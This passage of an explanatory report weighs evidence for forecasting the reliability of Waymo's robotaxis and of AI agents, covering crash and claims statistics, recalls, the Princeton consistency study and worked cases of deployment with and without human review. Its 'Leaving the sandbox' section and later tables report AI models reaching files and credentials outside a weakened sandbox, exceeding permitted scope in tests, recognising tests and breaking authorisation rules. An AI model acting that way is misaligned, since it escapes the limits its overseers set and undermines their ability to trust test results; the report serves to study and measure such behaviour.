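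Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 60 and 76 per cent. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to include adds uncertainty. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been only 37 per cent. For injury crashes, the institute found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The results for individual cities were less consistent. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but they cover injury crashes and give more weight to the streets its cars use most.

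Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

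The study counted two injury claims against Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 26. Even at the upper bound of its estimated rate, Waymo would have 76 per cent fewer claims than human drivers. People mainly claim against a driver they consider responsible, so these figures are also some evidence about fault.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, without using mileage. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fall the most. The method does not measure how often any company's cars crash.

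### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because its mileage is too low for a statistically significant comparison. News reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving its cars in 2025. In January a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither report suggests that Waymo's software caused the death.

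With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. If no more people die, Waymo will need about 578 million miles in total to show that its rate is below the human rate. At the pace of early 2026, it would reach that distance around the start of 2028.

The human figure includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison could leave out deaths that Waymo did not cause only if it left out those crashes too.

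The usual death rate for human drivers is also slightly unfair to Waymo as a comparison. It counts each death once, even if two human-driven cars collided, and divides by the miles driven by all cars. But a fatal collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car counts as one fatal crash against Waymo's miles alone. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore look less safe. The comparison should count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, on similar city streets.

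### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025 Waymo updated its fleet's software, changing how the cars predict the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on. As on the 737 MAX, a change to one part of the software had made an older feature dangerous.

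Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its inquiry in October over one incident, it reasoned that Waymo's fleet, which was driving two million miles a week, had probably done the same thing before. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter citing 19 incidents in Austin.

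The problem continued after the update. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school.

A later incident had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Correcting the software fault could not prevent every case, because the assistant's mistake led to the same dangerous behaviour.

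In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

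That is encouraging but hard to interpret. Schools close for much of the summer, and a car that passes a stopped bus gets a citation only if somebody records it. The right measure of exposure is the number of stopped school buses the cars meet.

### The San Francisco power cut and freeway work zones

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. Cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

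Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day. It announced an update that would tell the cars about power cuts so they could proceed with fewer requests. The average number of requests on an ordinary day would have been a poor predictor of this failure.

Another shared failure appeared on freeways, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly its whole American fleet to correct the software.

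Earlier recalls had other causes. In 2024 Waymo corrected its software after two cars hit the same towed pickup truck, and again after a car hit a utility pole. It issued another recall in 2025 after cars hit gates and chains.

Many unusual failures cause no crash and so hardly affect the crash rate. The school-bus incidents, the stationary cars in San Francisco and the Waymo that Hawkins describes blocking an ambulance in Austin could all have had serious consequences without adding a crash to the record.

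### Verdict on each criterion

The evidence is good enough to forecast the rate of injury crashes in the five cities, but not the death rate or the next unusual failure.

| Criterion | Minor crashes | Serious injuries | Deaths | Unusual events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy measurement | Met for injuries; weaker for damage alone | Mostly met, though some police reports arrive late | Partly met, because Waymo does not report deaths separately | Not met |
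| Enough exposure | Met | Met for a rate well below the human one | Not met | Not met |
| Forecasts that come true | Promising, but nobody has published one to score | Promising, but there are few events | Untested | Not met |
| Fewer new kinds of failure | Probably met for common crash types | Too few events to judge | Too few events to judge | Not met |
| Numerical standards and priced risk | Partly met, through claims data | Partly met, through claims data | Not met | Not met |

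How far to trust forecasts for minor crashes depends on how stable the record has been. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the reduction is 82 per cent. Someone who forecast in 2023 that the difference would persist would have been right, although this was harder to know at the time.

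Waymo could remove this doubt by publishing a forecast of its injury crashes before each half-year. If the crash rate stays the same, its cars should have between about 49 and 86 injury crashes over the next 100 million miles in the same cities. Two or three accurate forecasts, across several software versions, would meet the criterion. A count above the range would be evidence that the software or the driving conditions had changed.

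Over the same distance, we should expect about one crash causing serious injury. Five or more would be good evidence that the rate had risen, even though five is far below the 21 expected from human drivers. If there were none, the verdict would stay much the same.

More miles of ordinary driving would add little evidence about how the cars handle unusual events. Waymo would need to publish every kind of failure, including those without a crash, with the date it first occurred and how often its cars met the conditions that caused it. The cars would look more predictable in unusual events if new kinds of failure became rarer while the fleet moved onto more freeways and into more cities, and if the cars got through another large power cut without blocking the streets.

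Standards are the least developed part of the evidence. UL 4600, a leading safety standard for driverless vehicles, specifies what a company's safety argument must cover but sets no maximum crash rate. Regulators could now set a limit for injury crashes, since the driving record is large enough to test it. Checking a limit for deaths would require hundreds of millions more miles of driving.

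## Judging AI agents built on language models

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rates. Companies that run AI agents rarely publish how many tasks the agents attempt, and a "task" can range from answering a question about luggage to doing a day of programming. Most public evidence about agents therefore comes from tests, and Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran one of the most detailed.

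### The Princeton study

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known errors.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. On τ-bench, another language model checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

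From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of the same task |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | The mix of actions on each run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions on each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of tool calls on each run |
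| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when formats change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successful tasks and on failed ones |
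| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

An outside forecaster needs the measures of consistency and robustness as well as those the study lists under predictability. If an agent cancels a subscription when a customer writes "cancel my subscription" but fails when another writes "end my plan", its record with the first wording is a poor guide to how it will handle the second.

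### The consistency formula

If *p* is the share of runs on which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

The score is 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when half succeed and half fail. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five has *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
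| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund on three runs and denies the same request on the other two. It would score 0.04. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

An agent that fails every time scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 per cent of attempts. One that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while one with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task would score 0.04 over many runs. Only the first resembles the invoice program, whose failures staff could plan around because it always failed on handwritten invoices.

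The score also sets a limit on how well anyone can forecast single outcomes, since the best possible average Brier score is (1 − *C*)/4. For an agent with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at a task, that is 0.16. High consistency makes good forecasts possible, but forecasters still have to find out which tasks the agent fails.

Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but it would average 0.2, because four or all five runs would often have the same result by chance. The bias shrinks with more runs.

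### Results over 24 months of models

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but they do not rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and their use of computing power was erratic, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

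Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models.

Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reduce human review. Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 refund decisions, 500 of them wrong, and staff have time to check only the 2,000 drafts in which it is least confident:

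| | Errors among the 2,000 checked drafts | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is 95 per cent confident in every draft | About 100 | About 400 |
| The agent's lowest confidence falls on 90 per cent of the errors | 450 | 50 |

Both agents could be perfectly calibrated. Good calibration lets the airline forecast how many drafts will be wrong, but the airline needs good discrimination to decide which ones to check. The table assumes that staff catch every error in the drafts they check.

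The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which is a problem for an airline that wants an agent to handle money.

### What the study leaves open

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of agents' work, that they used one software set-up for each benchmark, and that the language model they used to judge safety may be unreliable. Turning off deliberate randomness may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. The choice of measures and their weights is also partly a matter of judgement, because variety is desirable in some tools, such as those for brainstorming.

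The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1 per cent, which most operators would consider much worse.

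The predictability score used in the average is 1 minus the Brier score, and it tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always states 80 per cent confidence scores 0.84. If both figures rise to 95 per cent, it scores 0.95, though it is no better at recognising its failures. Some of the small overall gain may therefore come from accuracy, which strengthens the study's conclusion that reliability has lagged behind.

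τ-bench is also too small to say much about rare errors. A model that did no serious harm in all 130 runs would have an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on its rate of serious harm. If five runs of one task provide no more information than one, the bound is 11 per cent.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The Princeton study includes models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none released in late 2026. Newer models still have trouble with consistency, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants.

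The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five had the ability to solve every group, since they did so when one success in several tries was enough. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two ways of scoring ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so an operator who switches to a cheaper model may lose much more consistency than that model's best results suggest.

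Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time. The drop alone therefore does not show that the errors are hard to forecast. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text, so an operator could send tasks with pictures to a person.

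The researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 2 to 4 per cent error rate does not predict the error rate on ordinary easy questions. They also tested single answers rather than agents. An agent that has to read ten screenshots correctly to finish a task could make such a mistake on any of them.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

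| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

A forecaster can use this variation without knowing how the agent works. Suppose a team has equal numbers of both types of task. Forecasting the average of 52 per cent for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting 79 per cent for one type and 25 per cent for the other gives 0.18, which is 29 per cent better.

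The rise over time has the opposite effect, making old forecasts too low. A manager who planned October's work from March's success rate would have expected half as many completed two-to-four-hour tasks as the agents delivered, so the record went out of date within seven months. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave to agents, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models.

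An agent's measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Without this help, their success rate on these tasks would have been less than half as high. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts also left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, such a chart shows a success rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

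### Leaving the sandbox

A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate an agent from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used files or credentials from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

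Mythos 5.2's rate is about 13 times lower than Mythos 5's, which is a large improvement in behaviour. A forecast based on Mythos 5's rate would have been wrong by that factor, and an equally large error in the other direction would be dangerous. The low rate may also not carry over to real use, since Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier models at recognising tests.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more runs testers need to see it. In the AISI test described by Anthropic, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would see no breach about 31 per cent of the time. At a rate of 3.1 per cent, the tester would see none 85 per cent of the time.

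Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but says Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A failure rate measured on one may therefore not apply to the other, particularly in those fields.

### Whether better models will make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100 per cent confidence.

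They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can study and the other on a different set each time. An agent may also do well on a benchmark and much worse after a small change in wording. They expect this situation to last because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

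The objection is stronger for a fixed and fairly easy job. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of attempts must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed. If refund agents become that accurate, the consistency score will add little information to the success rate.

High accuracy does not limit how bad the remaining failures are. One failure in 100 might be a clumsy email or a deleted database. Greater ability can also come with more violations. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents delegated work to other agents, and in some hierarchies longer chains of delegation led to more violations of authorisation rules, even when those chains completed more of the work.

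People also give more capable agents harder work and wider permissions, so the overall failure rate need not approach zero. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Better models may well make separate reliability measures unnecessary for some routine jobs, but probably not for work at the edge of what agents can do.

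### Refunds with human review

Suppose a small airline receives 10,000 refund requests a month, none for more than £500. An agent reads each request and drafts a decision, but cannot issue refunds. A member of staff approves or corrects every draft. The airline forecasts that staff will find errors in 4 to 6 per cent of drafts each month.

In the table, "within reach" means the airline could meet the pass mark with its own records in a few months. The pass marks are examples, and another airline could reasonably choose different ones.

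| Criterion | Pass mark and reason | Present evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy measurement | Staff catch 90 per cent of planted errors. If they caught 80 per cent, a true error rate of 5 per cent would look like 4. | Staff see every draft, but the airline has to test how well they check. | Within reach |
| Enough exposure | 1,800 checked drafts for each version, enough to measure a 5 per cent rate to within about one percentage point. | This takes less than a week. | Within reach |
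| Forecasts that come true | Three monthly forecasts in a row, one of them after a change of model, because one success could be luck. | Calibration has improved, but results still vary between runs. | Within reach for the monthly rate, not for single drafts |
| Fewer new kinds of failure | At most 1 error in 100 is of a new kind. That is about five a month, few enough to add to the reviewers' instructions. | Wrong amounts are the most common violation on τ-bench, but tests may miss unusual requests. | Plausible but unproven |
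| Numerical standards and priced risk | A contract sets a maximum error rate, and someone has priced the loss at that rate, so a breach has a known cost. | Some insurers sell performance guarantees, but no general standard sets a limit for refund agents. | Partly met |

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a narrow use of an AI system in a university course, where it examined 247 students on programming exercises in 546 sittings. No staff member was in the room or reviewed a grade before the system recorded it, but students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code.

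Students appealed 23 of 461 graded results, about 5 per cent. Thirteen of the appeals came from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student. Operators hope for this pattern, because one correction dealt with more than half of the appeals.

The error rate can be higher than the appeal rate, because a student has little reason to appeal a grade that is too high, just as a customer may keep quiet about a refund that is too generous. Staff who review every refund draft can catch errors in both directions.

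### Open-ended work without supervision

Suppose a software company gives an agent 1,000 varied tasks a day. The agent works for hours with internet access, passwords and permission to change live systems, and nobody checks the steps. The company wants fewer than one severe unauthorised action per million tasks, which at this rate means fewer than one about every three years.

| Criterion | Pass mark and reason | Present evidence | Verdict |
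|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy measurement | Monitors catch 90 per cent of planted violations, and rates in tests and in use differ by less than a factor of two. Otherwise a clean record means little. | Models often recognise tests, and one incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for about seven months. | Not met |
| Enough exposure | 3.3 million tasks on one version without a detected severe action, by the 3/*n* rule with 90 per cent detection. | This would take the company nine years, and developers replace models within months. | Not met |
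| Forecasts that come true | Forecasts of minor violations are within a factor of two for three versions in a row. Severe ones are too rare to score. | The sandbox rate changed by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. | Not met |
| Fewer new kinds of failure | No new severe kind for a year while permissions stay the same, because nobody is present to stop one. | Anthropic was still reporting new groups of unintended actions in October 2026. | Not met |
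| Numerical standards and priced risk | A standard limits unauthorised actions per task, and insurers base prices on measured rates, so that outsiders can check the claim. | Neither exists yet for such agents. | Not met |

Several companies could combine their records. If 28 companies each ran 1,000 tasks a day on the same version, they would reach 3.3 million tasks in four months. But they would have to use the agent in similar ways and report violations honestly, and the developer might be about to replace that version by the time they finished.

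### Why the verdicts differ

Both companies could be using the same model. The software company needs about 1,800 times as many tasks to support its claim, mainly because it is forecasting something much rarer and more harmful. The airline can tolerate hundreds of faulty drafts a month because a draft has no effect until someone approves it.

Human review also gives the airline the evidence it needs, because each approval or correction adds a checked result from real use. The airline does not have to rely on a test that the model might detect. The software company has to build separate monitors and then find out what they miss.

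The airline's verdict depends on its staff as much as on the agent. With 500 faulty drafts a month, reviewers who catch 90 per cent let 50 errors through. If they grow used to approving drafts and catch only half, 250 get through, although the agent has not changed. The reviewers are therefore part of the system class, and the airline should keep planting errors after the first few months.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. They propose that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how well its authority fits the checks around it. An agent with too much authority for its checks creates risk, while one with too little causes unnecessary delay. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and interviews cannot measure how often agents fail.

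The software company could apply the same idea by dividing up its work. An agent that watches training runs and alerts an engineer doesn't need permission to change anything, and the company can count its missed and false alarms within weeks. Writing code can also be a narrow use if a person reviews each change before it reaches a live system. The company would then need the much stricter evidence only for tasks where the agent acts alone and its mistakes are hard to undo.
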